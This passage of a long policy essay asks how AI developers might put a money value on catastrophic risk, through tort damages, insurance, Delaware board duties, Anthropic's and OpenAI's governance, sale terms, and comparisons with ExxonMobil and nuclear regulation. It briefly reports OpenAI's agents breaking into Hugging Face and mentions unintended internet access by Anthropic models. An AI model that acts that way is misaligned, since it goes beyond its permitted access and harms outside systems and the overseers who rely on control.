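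N is close to what a company's internal valuation should produce. Weil defines it as the harm that a reasonable person with the developer's information would have expected when the developer trained or deployed the model. The court may use the accident to identify which dangers to examine, but it shouldn't raise the probabilities because the accident happened. If a developer had charged itself the full N beforehand, it would already have had the incentive Weil wants courts to create.

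The calculation is least reliable when smaller accidents are rare. Weil defines CT as expected harm but suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done. Suppose the only possible smaller accident costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of happening. If the court uses the actual $1 billion, the developer owes $116 billion after the accident, but its expected payment beforehand is only 5% of that, or $5.8 billion. If the court uses the expected $50 million, the developer owes twenty times as much, $2.3 trillion. Its expected payment would then be correct if it could pay in full, but a company worth $1.4 trillion can't, so the judgment-proof problem returns.

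Weil conceded a similar point in the comments on his summary of the article, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, where he wrote that the framework would work poorly if developers expected few warning accidents. He also accepted that a developer might prevent the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk, which is why he wants the formula to give heavy weight to EP.

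American law is a further obstacle because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. The Constitution also limits their ratio to ordinary damages, and the patients' award above would be 116 times the damages for their injuries. In a commentary for LawAI, Weil replied that the malice requirement fits poorly with the aim of deterrence and that state courts have the power to change it. He thinks legislation is more likely to succeed, and a statute could also announce the new rule before the first accident.

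Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that suitable smaller accidents may be hard to identify and that juries' estimates would be ad hoc and vary widely. Developers might then decide that hiring good lawyers is a safer investment than building good safeguards. On the AXRP podcast, Weil argued that juries don't need to be precise, because developers respond to what they expect to pay and random errors cancel out. That argument fails when an award could exceed what the company is worth. If juries are equally likely to award nothing or $2 trillion, the average award is $1 trillion, but a company worth $1.4 trillion can pay at most that amount, so it expects to pay only $700 billion.

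Weil argues more convincingly that every policy has to deal with uncertainty about the risk. A regulator who writes safety rules must know how large the danger is and which precautions work. Weil prefers liability to a tax on AI because two models of the same size may differ greatly in risk.

Some developers may not believe in the danger at all, so Weil would also require them to buy liability insurance, which means persuading a more cautious company to take the risk. He would set the line between insurable and uninsurable harm low at first and raise it for developers who could show they had bought more cover. If Anthropic's warning about capacity is right, the line might stay low, and a strict requirement could amount to a ban.

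### Government as insurer

When private insurers won't cover a risk, governments sometimes do. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the US government agreed to cover part of the losses from nuclear accidents beyond what private insurance would pay, and Congress limited what the industry could owe. Trout argues that a government carries some of this risk even without a formal scheme, because it can't credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help. Charging an industry in advance at least makes it pay part of the cost.

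The nuclear fees were a poor guide to risk. According to Trout, the government set each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed amount, so better training or maintenance did not reduce the fee. An AI fee based only on computing power would have the same flaw.

Trout proposes a compulsory government scheme in which developers pay a fee for each large training run, based on its estimated risk. A government agency would put a value on each kind of disaster and take the probabilities from a regular survey of independent experts and developers. If the estimated chance of a $5 trillion disaster were 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $500 million. To keep developers from lowering their own fees, the agency could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

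The survey would reward experts for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 30% of the experts choose "1 in 1,000" and the group predicted that only 15% would, that answer earns a reward. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same. But honest experts can still be wrong, and Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

Trout notes that governments couldn't pay after an existential disaster either. A fee collected before training doesn't depend on anyone being able to pay afterwards, which is its main advantage over damages and insurance. But it would be an official price based on the same uncertain probabilities as the company's internal value.

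### The part no market prices

The table divides the average loss per incident in the earlier Pareto example according to who could pay for it.

| Part of the loss | Who could pay | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $10 billion | Insurers, at most | 79% | 22% | 2% |
| $10 billion to $1.4 trillion | The developer, from its own assets | 19% | 33% | 11% |
| Above $1.4 trillion | Nobody | 2% | 44% | 87% |

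The top row overstates what insurance would cover. A $300 million policy like the one reported for OpenAI would cover 10% of the average loss with the thinnest tail and about 0.1% with the fattest. A catastrophe bond would add little money, but its spread would give an upper limit on the probability of its trigger. Liability covers the losses in the middle row if a court finds the developer responsible. Weil's damages and Trout's fee are attempts to charge for the risk in the bottom row, and both rely on expert estimates because no market trades that risk.

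A company could still use outside prices as a partial check on its internal value. It could split that value at its policy limit and compare the part below the limit with the insurer's expected loss. A large mismatch would be a good reason to re-examine the whole estimate. A match would be little evidence that the part above the limit is right, because that part depends much more on the exponent. Across the three exponents, the average loss below a $10 billion limit ranges from $2.4 billion to $4.3 billion, while the average loss above it ranges from $0.6 billion to $204 billion.

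## Using the value in board decisions and acquisitions

No market charges a developer for the largest losses, so the company's directors decide whether to count them. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations. Delaware law gives directors broad freedom to count such losses while they run a company, but much less when they sell an ordinary corporation.

### What Delaware law requires of directors

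Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder can rebut that presumption, the court will not review whether the decision was wise. A shareholder who sued the board in the release example would probably lose, whether the board waited three months and gave up $4 billion or released and took the 0.1% risk.

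Directors of an ordinary company must connect their choice with shareholders' interests. In eBay v. Newmark (2010), a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence that the controllers of the classified-advertising site Craigslist had adopted to protect its public-service culture. The court held that a for-profit company can't openly follow a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders. Counting the full $5 trillion loss costs shareholders $2.6 billion on average, so a board that gave concern for outsiders as its only reason would be taking a legal risk. In practice, most boards could also cite the company's reputation or the threat of regulation, and a court would usually accept those reasons.

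Directors also have a duty to monitor. In the Caremark case (1996), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors can be liable for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight. Shareholders seldom win such cases because they have to show bad faith, but two later decisions made the duty stricter for safety. Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because, according to the complaint, the board had no committee, regular discussion or reporting system for food safety, which was "mission critical" for the company. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed similar claims against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and allegedly did little to investigate after the first crash.

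Preventing catastrophic misuse is arguably as central to an AI developer as clean factories are to Blue Bell, although no court appears to have decided this. A regular report to the board on expected harm would help directors show that they were monitoring the risk. But a report that only rated the risk in words, such as "very low", might serve just as well, because directors' duty is to have a working system and respond to its warnings, whatever value they put on a death.

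Shareholders also bring these suits on the company's behalf, so they can recover only what the company lost. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. Even a successful claim therefore gives directors a reason to protect only the company's own $1.4 trillion, not the other $3.6 trillion in the release example.

### A duty to balance without weights

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit stated in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit, as quoted in HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*, is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity."

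This status removes the problem in the Craigslist case, since directors can openly give up profit for outsiders' sake. It does not settle how much they should give up. Let S be shareholders' gain from a release, H the expected harm to outsiders, and w the weight that directors give a dollar of that harm. They release if

S > w·H

In the release example, S is $4 billion and H is $5 billion, excluding any damages the company might pay. A director who sets w, the weight on outsiders' losses, at 0.75 would release, while one who sets it at 0.85 would wait. The Delaware statute doesn't specify w. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Almost any good-faith choice passes that test, including one that would require a weight of 0.1.

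A stated price would fix w at 1, or at another figure the board was willing to defend. The board could then see whether it had valued the same harm at $5 trillion in March and $1 trillion in June, when a competitor was about to launch. The calculation would also be evidence that the decision was informed. A court still wouldn't check the figure, and directors who ignored their own price would probably avoid liability if they could give a reason. The company could make the price binding by writing it into its charter, but it would then have to amend the charter whenever the estimate of the loss changed.

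The people who would suffer the harm can't enforce the balance, because the statute gives them no claim against the directors. Only shareholders can sue, and in a listed company they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A shareholder with $2 million in an AI company is more likely to complain that the board gave up too much profit than too little. PBCs have to report to shareholders on their public benefit only every other year, and they don't have to publish the report. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania quoted by HeadTopics, says the meaning of socially responsible AI is "really contestable". A money value wouldn't settle that dispute, but it would show which harms the directors had counted.

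### Control of Anthropic

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* who could refuse when the company's commercial interests and mission conflict. For most releases, the answer is still the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. A board committee helps oversee safety, according to Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. Above the managers, power is split between the seven founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

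The founders jointly hold a single "Class F" share that, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), carries 50.1% of the shareholder vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. The share lapses only if a supermajority of the founders redeems it, or if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days and a further 450-day transition then ends. The trust owns no economic stake but elects four of the seven directors. Even after the founders' share lapses, other shareholders would need 85% of all ordinary voting shares to take those four seats back.

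Although the trust has a majority on the board, it might be sure of only three of the seven votes in a dispute with the founders. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust can't appoint or remove the fourth director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Sharma also mentions extra approval requirements for one seat.

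The founders could also try to remove the trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that this would require the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a powerful model, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". After reading the filing closely, thezvi also concluded that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He noted that employees who pledge shares to charity receive special shares that vote on such matters.

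The people whose votes could remove the trust have a financial motive to favor release. NPR puts each founder's stake at more than $20 billion and the combined stake of the 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. If a delay lowered the share price by 1%, the average employee would lose about $440,000. If release carried a 0.1% chance of a disaster that wiped out the company, the same employee's expected loss would be about $44,000. An employee who considered only their shares would therefore vote to release, which is another case of the judgment-proof problem.

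Tallarita's objection has limits. A single founder could block the trust's removal, and many employees joined because they care about safety. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the personal motive, though a founder might also want more to give away. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said at the listing that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. The company held back its Mythos model for months, but Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed out to NPR that the founders and the trust agreed about that delay, at a time when Anthropic thought it was ahead. The Mythos delay is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a delay meant losing its lead.

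Outside shareholders can do little if the trust's rules are broken. Sharma found that they can enforce the trust agreement only as a group with at least 10% of the relevant votes, held continuously for a year and throughout the lawsuit. With the company valued at about $968 billion at the midpoint of its offering range, such a group would probably need tens of billions of dollars' worth of shares. The trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share can each enforce the agreement too, but at least one of them would presumably be a party to the dispute.

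### Paying for a 90-day pause

Sharma proposes that before a board approves a launch, it should ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay. The model would cover continuing computing bills, existing promises to customers, and the effects on cash, profit forecasts and staff pay. He calls the 90 days a stress test, not a universal standard. The test is meant to show whether the company could afford to use its own safeguards.

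Based on public figures, Anthropic would pass. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $16.8 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so its costs were about $17.4 billion. It had about $132 billion in cash and investments, excluding the money it raised from the listing. It could pay a quarter's costs with no revenue and keep most of its cash. Delaying one new model would also leave the revenue from existing models largely intact.

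A longer delay could be much more dangerous. The Business Times puts Anthropic's commitments at about $900 billion, nearly all for computing, with about $70 billion due within a year. Amodei said in February that if a company's growth arrived a year later than planned, "you go bankrupt". These contracts limit future boards as effectively as any voting rule. A company that takes its internal value seriously would have to consider it when signing for computing capacity, because each fixed payment raises the cost of a later pause.

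The finance chief's model estimates what a delay would cost the company, but not what it would cost customers or how much harm it would prevent. The internal value supplies the missing estimate of harm. Sharma also wants the person responsible for any override of a pause to be named, and the reasons recorded, before release. If that record had to include the profit the company would lose by pausing and the risk it would add by releasing, the board could calculate the value of harm implied by each override. In the earlier 90-day example, overriding the pause would make sense only if the average incident cost less than $100 billion, and the board could ask whether the chief executive believed that.

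### OpenAI's mission-only rule

OpenAI reorganised its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation (PBC) in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake that CalMatters valued at $130 billion. Delaware's attorney general set conditions for not objecting, including that the nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them (Delaware News, 2025).

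OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires the PBC's charter to contain a rule that directors may consider only the mission on "safety and security issues". The agreement expressly forbids them to consider shareholders' financial interests on those issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

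The mission-only rule excludes profit from the comparison, but it doesn't give directors a way to calculate how much of the remaining benefit would justify one more percentage point of risk. In the 90-day example, leaving out the company's and its rivals' profits would cut the benefit of releasing now from $300 million to $250 million, and the break-even severity would fall from $100 billion to $83 billion. The rule changes the decision only if the average loss is between $83 billion and $100 billion.

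The effect would be larger if directors thought the mission meant safety alone. They would then have to accept any delay that reduced risk even slightly, and the company might never release anything. Nobody at OpenAI appears to read the rule that way. Directors could also bring profit back into their decisions by arguing that revenue pays for the research the mission depends on. They would still need a way to compare the mission's benefits with its dangers, and a price on risk could provide one without counting shareholders' interests.

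The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee enforces the rule and can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays, had caused others by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, found this encouraging but listed several weaknesses. OpenAI had not published what counts as a safety and security issue, so outsiders can't tell whether a launch date counts as one. The committee's members all work part-time, and there was no public sign that it had its own staff. As of September, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the board of the company the nonprofit is supposed to control.

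The campaign rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after earlier warnings. This is weak evidence, because directors who cared only about the mission could still have overlooked or misjudged those warnings. The case also shows that the rule is hard to check, because a director would breach it by weighing a forbidden consideration in their own mind. A director who ignored a written price would at least leave a discrepancy between the price and the decision.

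OpenAI's history suggests that legal authority may not be enough to make a board's decision hold. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being consistently candid with it. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had given the public almost no explanation. If concern about harm was the reason for the dismissal, an estimate of that harm might have helped the board persuade employees. The employees also had shares whose value depended on the outcome, as Anthropic's employees do now.

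### Selling the company

Under Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes (1986), directors who decide to sell control of an ordinary Delaware company for cash must seek the best price reasonably available for shareholders. The court held that concern for other groups is inappropriate during an auction among active bidders. Directors therefore can't accept a lower bid to protect the public, even if they could have delayed a product for that reason.

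The selling shareholders have no financial reason to object. In the release example, they count 28 cents of each dollar of expected harm before a sale. After a cash sale they count none of it, because they no longer own anything the disaster could destroy. If the buyer pays in its own shares, the sellers keep part of the exposure, but it is still limited to what the combined company is worth.

Gadinis told Ortutay that Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter shows the problem. He said Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum. This probably overstates the law. In the Airgas case (2011), a Delaware court allowed directors to keep blocking a takeover offer that many shareholders wanted, because the directors sincerely believed the company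 was worth more. But that defence also depends on value to shareholders, so it would not help directors whose only objection was harm to the public.

The directors of a PBC, by contrast, can take a lower bid from a safer buyer, because the statute makes no exception to the balancing duty for a sale. No Delaware court seems to have tested how much lower the bid could be. Directors who want to keep their jobs could also use this freedom to reject a high bid from a buyer who would replace them, and say that they were protecting humanity. The PBC standard is less strict than the test in a Revlon case, where the court examines whether directors acted reasonably. Setting a price on harm before any bids arrive would make such an excuse easier to detect.

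### Two bids for one developer

Suppose the board of a PBC receives two cash offers, Bid A for $40 billion and Bid B for $41 billion. The second bidder has weaker security, and the board's advisers think its ownership would add one percentage point to the chance of an incident costing at least $1 billion. The table uses the average losses from the earlier Pareto example, with its cap of $1,000 trillion.

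| Tail exponent | Average loss per incident | Added expected harm from B | Bid B less added harm | Better bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $3 billion | $30 million | $40.97 billion | B |
| 1 | $15 billion | $150 million | $40.85 billion | B |
| 0.7 | $208 billion | $2.1 billion | $38.9 billion | A |

An ordinary company's board would have to prefer B in every row. A PBC's board that gave a dollar of harm the same weight as a dollar for shareholders would choose B unless the average loss exceeded $100 billion, the same break-even severity as in the 90-day example. Its ranking of the options therefore depends on how much weight it gives to the fattest tail.

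The table overstates the case for Bid B by counting the extra $1 billion as a benefit. Most of that money moves from the buyer's shareholders to the seller's, which is not a gain for society. Some of it may be a real gain if the second bidder offers more because it would use the technology better. If the bidder offers more because it expects to spend less on safety, none of the money is a gain for society, and Bid A is better in every row. A PBC's directors may count their shareholders' gain because the law requires them to balance it against other interests, but they should ask why one bidder values the company more.

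They could also ask bidder B to change its plans. With an exponent of 0.7, B becomes the better offer if stricter security cuts the added risk from one percentage point to below 0.48. If B lowered its offer to pay for the security, it would remain the better offer only if the security cost and the remaining expected harm totaled less than $1 billion. For example, measures that cost $300 million and left 0.2 points of added risk, or about $420 million of expected harm, would total about $720 million. The one-point estimate is the main difficulty, because each bidder will dispute it and a board that prefers A has reason to keep it high. Outside assessors could rate both bidders' security by the same method before they learn the prices.

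### What control of OpenAI was worth

OpenAI's board faced a version of this question in February 2025. It was planning to free the company's commercial arm from the nonprofit's control and had to decide what the nonprofit should receive in return. A group led by Musk, who also owned the rival developer xAI, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's controlling interest. The board unanimously rejected the offer and said OpenAI was not for sale. Musk's lawyers said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI dropped its plan. Even a failed bid could give Musk leverage, because OpenAI would have found it hard to justify paying the nonprofit much less than an outsider had offered.

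How much of the $97.4 billion was for control depends on what the nonprofit's financial interest was worth. Nobody had set the nonprofit's share of the company at the time, so the table applies the 26% agreed later to three valuations of the whole company.

| Valuation of OpenAI | Value of 26% | Remainder of the bid |
|---|---|---|
| $157 billion (October 2024) | $41 billion | $57 billion |
| $300 billion (March 2025) | $78 billion | $19 billion |
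| $500 billion (October 2025) | $130 billion | −$33 billion |

The bid looks as if it includes a large payment for control if we use the first valuation, but it looks too low to cover even the shares if we use the last. OpenAI's value was rising so fast that a fair price in February could look too low by autumn.

None of these figures includes harm to outsiders. The nonprofit's control matters to the public because the nonprofit can replace directors and stop a release. If a new owner would have raised the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by about two percentage points, the added expected harm would have equalled the $97.4 billion bid. The board could have rejected the offer for that reason alone, or accepted it if it thought the current managers were more dangerous and the nonprofit could spend the money on safety. There is no sign that the board made either calculation, and it had ample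 other reasons to refuse, since the bidder was a rival who was suing the directors.

In May 2025 OpenAI changed its plan to keep the nonprofit in control. That month, in a letter answering critics of the conversion, it told California's attorney general that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations. The final terms gave the foundation both the shares and the right to appoint directors, so nobody had to put a separate price on control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called these terms a substantial improvement on the original proposal, but still contrary to the charitable mission.

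A future buyer would need the nonprofit's written approval to merge with OpenAI or buy its material assets. The nonprofit must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control. That is probably too little time for officials to estimate how a new owner would change the risk, unless OpenAI has already estimated the risk under its current owner.

### The promise to stop and assist

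OpenAI's charter promises that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. This resembles a sale without a price. One example the charter gives of a trigger is a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. The promise is meant to prevent a race in which each developer cuts back on precautions. The 2025 agreements kept the charter in force, but Not For Private Gain found little public indication of how OpenAI now regards the promise.

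An internal value could help OpenAI decide when to keep its commitment to stop. Suppose stopping would destroy the full $1.4 trillion value of the company in the release example. If the only danger were a $5 trillion disaster, stopping would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by at least 28 percentage points. If the danger were extinction, valued earlier at about $116,000 trillion, a cut of 1 in 83,000 would be enough. The social cost of stopping would be much less than $1.4 trillion, because customers could buy from the other project and its owners would gain much of what OpenAI's owners lost. At a social cost of $140 billion, stopping would need to cut the risk of the $5 trillion disaster by only 2.8 percentage points.

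OpenAI's directors would also have to judge that a competitor's project was safety-conscious. They could formally keep the promise but never find a project that qualified. Putting a price on harm wouldn't prevent this, but the directors would then have to state how much riskier they thought the other project was than their own.

### Due diligence, indemnities and escrow

A careful buyer investigates a developer before acquiring it, a process known as due diligence. For catastrophic risk, it would want records of incidents and near misses, details of the security around the model's weights, safeguard test results, and any promises to cover customers' losses. The seller may not know the answers. Before its retrospective review, Anthropic could have told a buyer in good faith that it knew of no cases of unintended internet access. A buyer should therefore ask how the seller searched for incidents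 as well as how many it found.

The buyer can also ask for an indemnity, which is the seller's promise to repay certain losses after the sale. To secure this promise, the parties may place part of the price in escrow, where a third party holds it for an agreed period, often a year or two. If the $40 billion sale included a $4 billion escrow for AI incidents, the escrow would cover about 16% of the average loss under the same distribution with an exponent of 1, and a little over 1% with an exponent of 0.7. It would also expire long before some of the risks had passed, since a thief could misuse stolen weights years later.

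An ordinary escrow protects the buyer rather than the public, because if the buyer can pay the victims anyway, the escrow only determines whether the buyer or the seller bears the cost. It may also make the buyer less careful, since the seller pays for incidents that happen under the buyer's management. The contract can limit the indemnity to causes that existed before the sale, such as an undisclosed theft of model weights, but after a disaster the two sides would argue about the cause. Anthropic is now a listed company, and buyers of listed companies usually get no indemnity, because the sellers are thousands of shareholders who have already been paid.

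For losses this large, terms that make an incident less likely are worth more than terms that provide compensation afterward. The seller could require the buyer to keep specified safeguards and to give an independent body the right to delay releases. Unilever accepted similar terms when it bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company the next year, and sales there continued. The independent board sued but failed to get a court order blocking the sale.

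Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, use the Ben & Jerry's case to criticise the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026), reporting on their paper, counted only three for-profit companies that have ever given guardians of a mission power over investors, two of which had already been through a serious breakdown. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI nonprofit elect directors, while the Ben & Jerry's board depended on a contract with its owner. A seller that wanted its safeguards to outlast a sale would therefore do better to secure seats on the buyer's board, or a veto over releases, than a right to sue after a release.

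## Checking that the stated value is the one used

Trustees with a veto over releases can rely on an internal value only if the company applies it. Suppose a developer gives its trustees the earlier price of $2.08 billion per percentage point of risk. At that price it should wait in the 90-day example, where the delay costs $300 million and cuts the risk by 0.3 points, but it releases the model anyway. The trustees see only the release, so they can't tell what led to it. The safety staff may have lowered their estimate of the risk reduction to 0.14 points, which makes the delay worth only $291 million. The finance department may have lowered the price to $950 million a point, or the chief executive may have seen the right calculation and overruled it.

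Anyone checking a decision has to check separately that the risk estimate is sound, that the company fixed its price for the risk before it knew what applying that price would cost, and that the decision followed from both the estimate and the price. Each check needs its own evidence. For example, a dated document can prove when the company set the price, but not whether 0.3 points was a reasonable estimate.

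### People v. ExxonMobil

New York's attorney general sued the oil company ExxonMobil in 2018, alleging that it had not used its stated price for carbon. The state lost completely at trial in December 2019 and decided not to appeal, according to a letter from a lawyer for ExxonMobil (Anderson, 2020).

ExxonMobil had two sets of carbon cost figures. The public set, which it called a "proxy cost" of carbon, reached $60 a ton in 2030 and $80 in 2040 for developed countries. Forecasters used it to estimate how far climate policies of every kind would reduce world demand for oil and gas, and therefore what prices the company could expect. The internal set, the "GHG costs" (for greenhouse gases), was in a planning guide sent to about 150 business units. Planners used it to estimate how much a project's own emissions would cost. These figures were generally lower because they covered only direct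 charges. Planners could replace them if they knew more about local rules.

The New York Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Pretrial Memorandum* (2019) argued that investors would have thought ExxonMobil's public figure of $80 a ton also applied to its projects. Until mid-2014, the company's internal guide went no higher than $40 a ton in developed countries and included no cost in the main projections for other countries. In May 2014, the company's greenhouse gas manager warned that two recent reports had "implied" that it used the public figures to evaluate investments. ExxonMobil then raised the internal figures for developed countries to match. When planners applied them to the oil sands in Alberta, Canada, they found "massive GHG costs". According to the state, management told them to assume instead that Alberta's existing rules would stay unchanged for decades, which came to about $5 a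 ton. A project that emits a million tons in 2040 would then have an expense of about $5 million for that year instead of $80 million.

The judge accepted that there were two sets of figures, as the state had acknowledged before the first witness testified, but he found nothing misleading about them. ExxonMobil's reports had said that business units must include greenhouse gas costs "where appropriate", and Alberta's law taxed only a percentage of emissions, so a planner who used the local rule was arguably accurate. Witnesses said the 2014 change reflected a forecast that governments would adopt a uniform carbon tax by 2030. No witness supported the state's view that the company made the change to correct a misleading report.

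The state had to show that a false statement would have mattered to a reasonable investor, but not that ExxonMobil meant to deceive anyone. It called no investor who claimed to have been misled. It used testimony from one stock analyst, who had read the reports about a year late and had not changed his view of the company. Justice Ostrager concluded that no reasonable investor would have acted on speculative costs decades in the future for unidentified projects.

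One of the state's experts at the trial took 27 of ExxonMobil's internal economic models and replaced the project costs with the public figures. The projects still returned 12.7% a year on average, and he had not shown that any of them would become unprofitable. He conceded that at least 19 of the models were not used for investment decisions, and he did not know whether senior managers had seen any of them. The law firm White & Case (2019) recorded ExxonMobil's argument that the state had not identified any project decision that the higher cost would have changed.

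That argument is sound but incomplete, because a company with limited capital ranks its projects and may reject profitable ones. If the public price cut one project's return from 15% to 11% while another offered 13%, the company would switch to the second, though both would still make money. The state never tested this because it could not connect the models to decisions.

The ExxonMobil case shows how hard it is for an outsider to check whether a company uses the price it states. The state needed three and a half years of investigation, millions of pages and dozens of witnesses to learn how the company used its prices, and the court, which ruled for ExxonMobil, decided only whether investors had been misled. A company that states a price but reserves the right to apply it "where appropriate" has promised very little. Most AI developers use similar phrases, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate",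 for major steps like pausing development, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), another version of the study of twelve frameworks described earlier.

### Nuclear plants and a price set by the regulator

American nuclear regulation avoids part of this problem because the regulator sets the price and the plant's owner files the calculation. The practice comes from the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions. In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), a federal appeals court held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to consider ways to reduce the harm from severe accidents before licensing a plant. The commission later extended the analysis to license renewals, which let plants run for another 20 years. The NRC's *Revisions to Environmental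 Review for Renewal of Nuclear Power Plant Operating Licenses* requires the applicant to prepare the environmental evaluation that the agency uses in its own study.

To compare a safeguard's cost with the radiation it would prevent, the owner needs a value for a person-rem, which is a dose of one rem (a unit of radiation) to one person. In its *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy*, the NRC multiplies the value of a statistical life by the chance that one rem causes a fatal cancer:

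$9.0 million × 0.00058 = $5,220, rounded to $5,200 (in 2014 dollars)

Property damage is a separate item. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of an accident that would expose the surrounding population to 3 million person-rem and destroy $6 billion of property. These figures are invented, but the steps follow the usual method:

- expected dose: 3 million ÷ 50,000 = 60 person-rem a year, worth $312,000;
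- expected property loss: $6 billion ÷ 50,000 = $120,000 a year;
- total over 20 years at a 7% discount rate: about $4.6 million.

A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $2.3 million. The owner would list it as worthwhile at a cost of $1.5 million but not at $5 million. The NRC's guidance for licence renewals calls for further analysis of safeguards whose cost is within a factor of two to five of their benefit, which would include the $5 million one. This margin is useful when the estimates are rough, as an AI company's would be.

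Both reviewers and opponents of the plant can repeat every step of such a filing. When the owner of Indian Point, north of New York City, applied to renew its licences, New York State objected to the assumption that workers could decontaminate land in 60 to 120 days. In 2016 the commissioners agreed that the owner had not justified its clean-up figures and ordered further calculations. Outsiders could not have raised a comparable objection to ExxonMobil's planning guide because they had not seen it.

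The probability of an accident is the least reliable input. In the hypothetical plant, removing all the risk is worth $4.6 million, so no safeguard can be worth more than that. If accidents are ten times as likely as estimated, the limit is $46 million, and the owner has wrongly rejected many safeguards as too expensive. Nuclear engineers can at least base their estimates on decades of data about how often pumps and valves fail.

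A price set in advance can also go out of date. The commission adopted $1,000 per person-rem as an interim measure in 1975, after published studies had suggested values from $10 to $980. It raised the figure to $2,000 in 1995 and left it there for about two decades without adjusting for inflation. The same formula would give about $8,200 using the Department of Transportation's current value of a statistical life, $14.2 million. The regulation on routine releases from plants still uses $1,000.

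The harm that the price covered changed too. Until 1985 the $1,000 stood only for damage to health, but the staff then decided that the same $1,000 stood for all losses outside the plant, including property. Ten years later the commission separated property damage again. An AI company could likewise keep its price per percentage point while widening the list of incidents the price covers, so a record of the price has to include that list.

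The most serious criticism is that the filing does not bind anyone. The environmental law requires the commission only to consider safeguards, and in licence renewals the commission has generally required a worthwhile safeguard only if it concerned the ageing of the plant. An owner can therefore calculate that a safeguard is worth twice its cost, file the result and never install the safeguard. This may help keep owners honest, since they lose little by reporting an unwelcome result. If AI companies had to follow their own calculations, they would have a much stronger reason to bias the inputs.

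### Britain's test

British safety law requires employers to make the comparison. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The "as low as reasonably practicable" test described earlier comes from this ruling. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer accused of doing too little has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

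The law does not define "grossly", but Britain's safety regulator has put figures on the multiplier, which it calls the disproportion factor. In evidence to the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant, it suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, and for the public a factor of 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high. At a factor of 10, the owner of the invented plant would have to spend up to about $23 million on a safeguard that halved the risk, and so would have to buy the $5 million one. At a factor of 2, the limit is $4.6 million, so the owner could refuse. Because the factor determines whether the owner must buy the safeguard, an owner who chooses it after learning the safeguard's cost can avoid much of the test.

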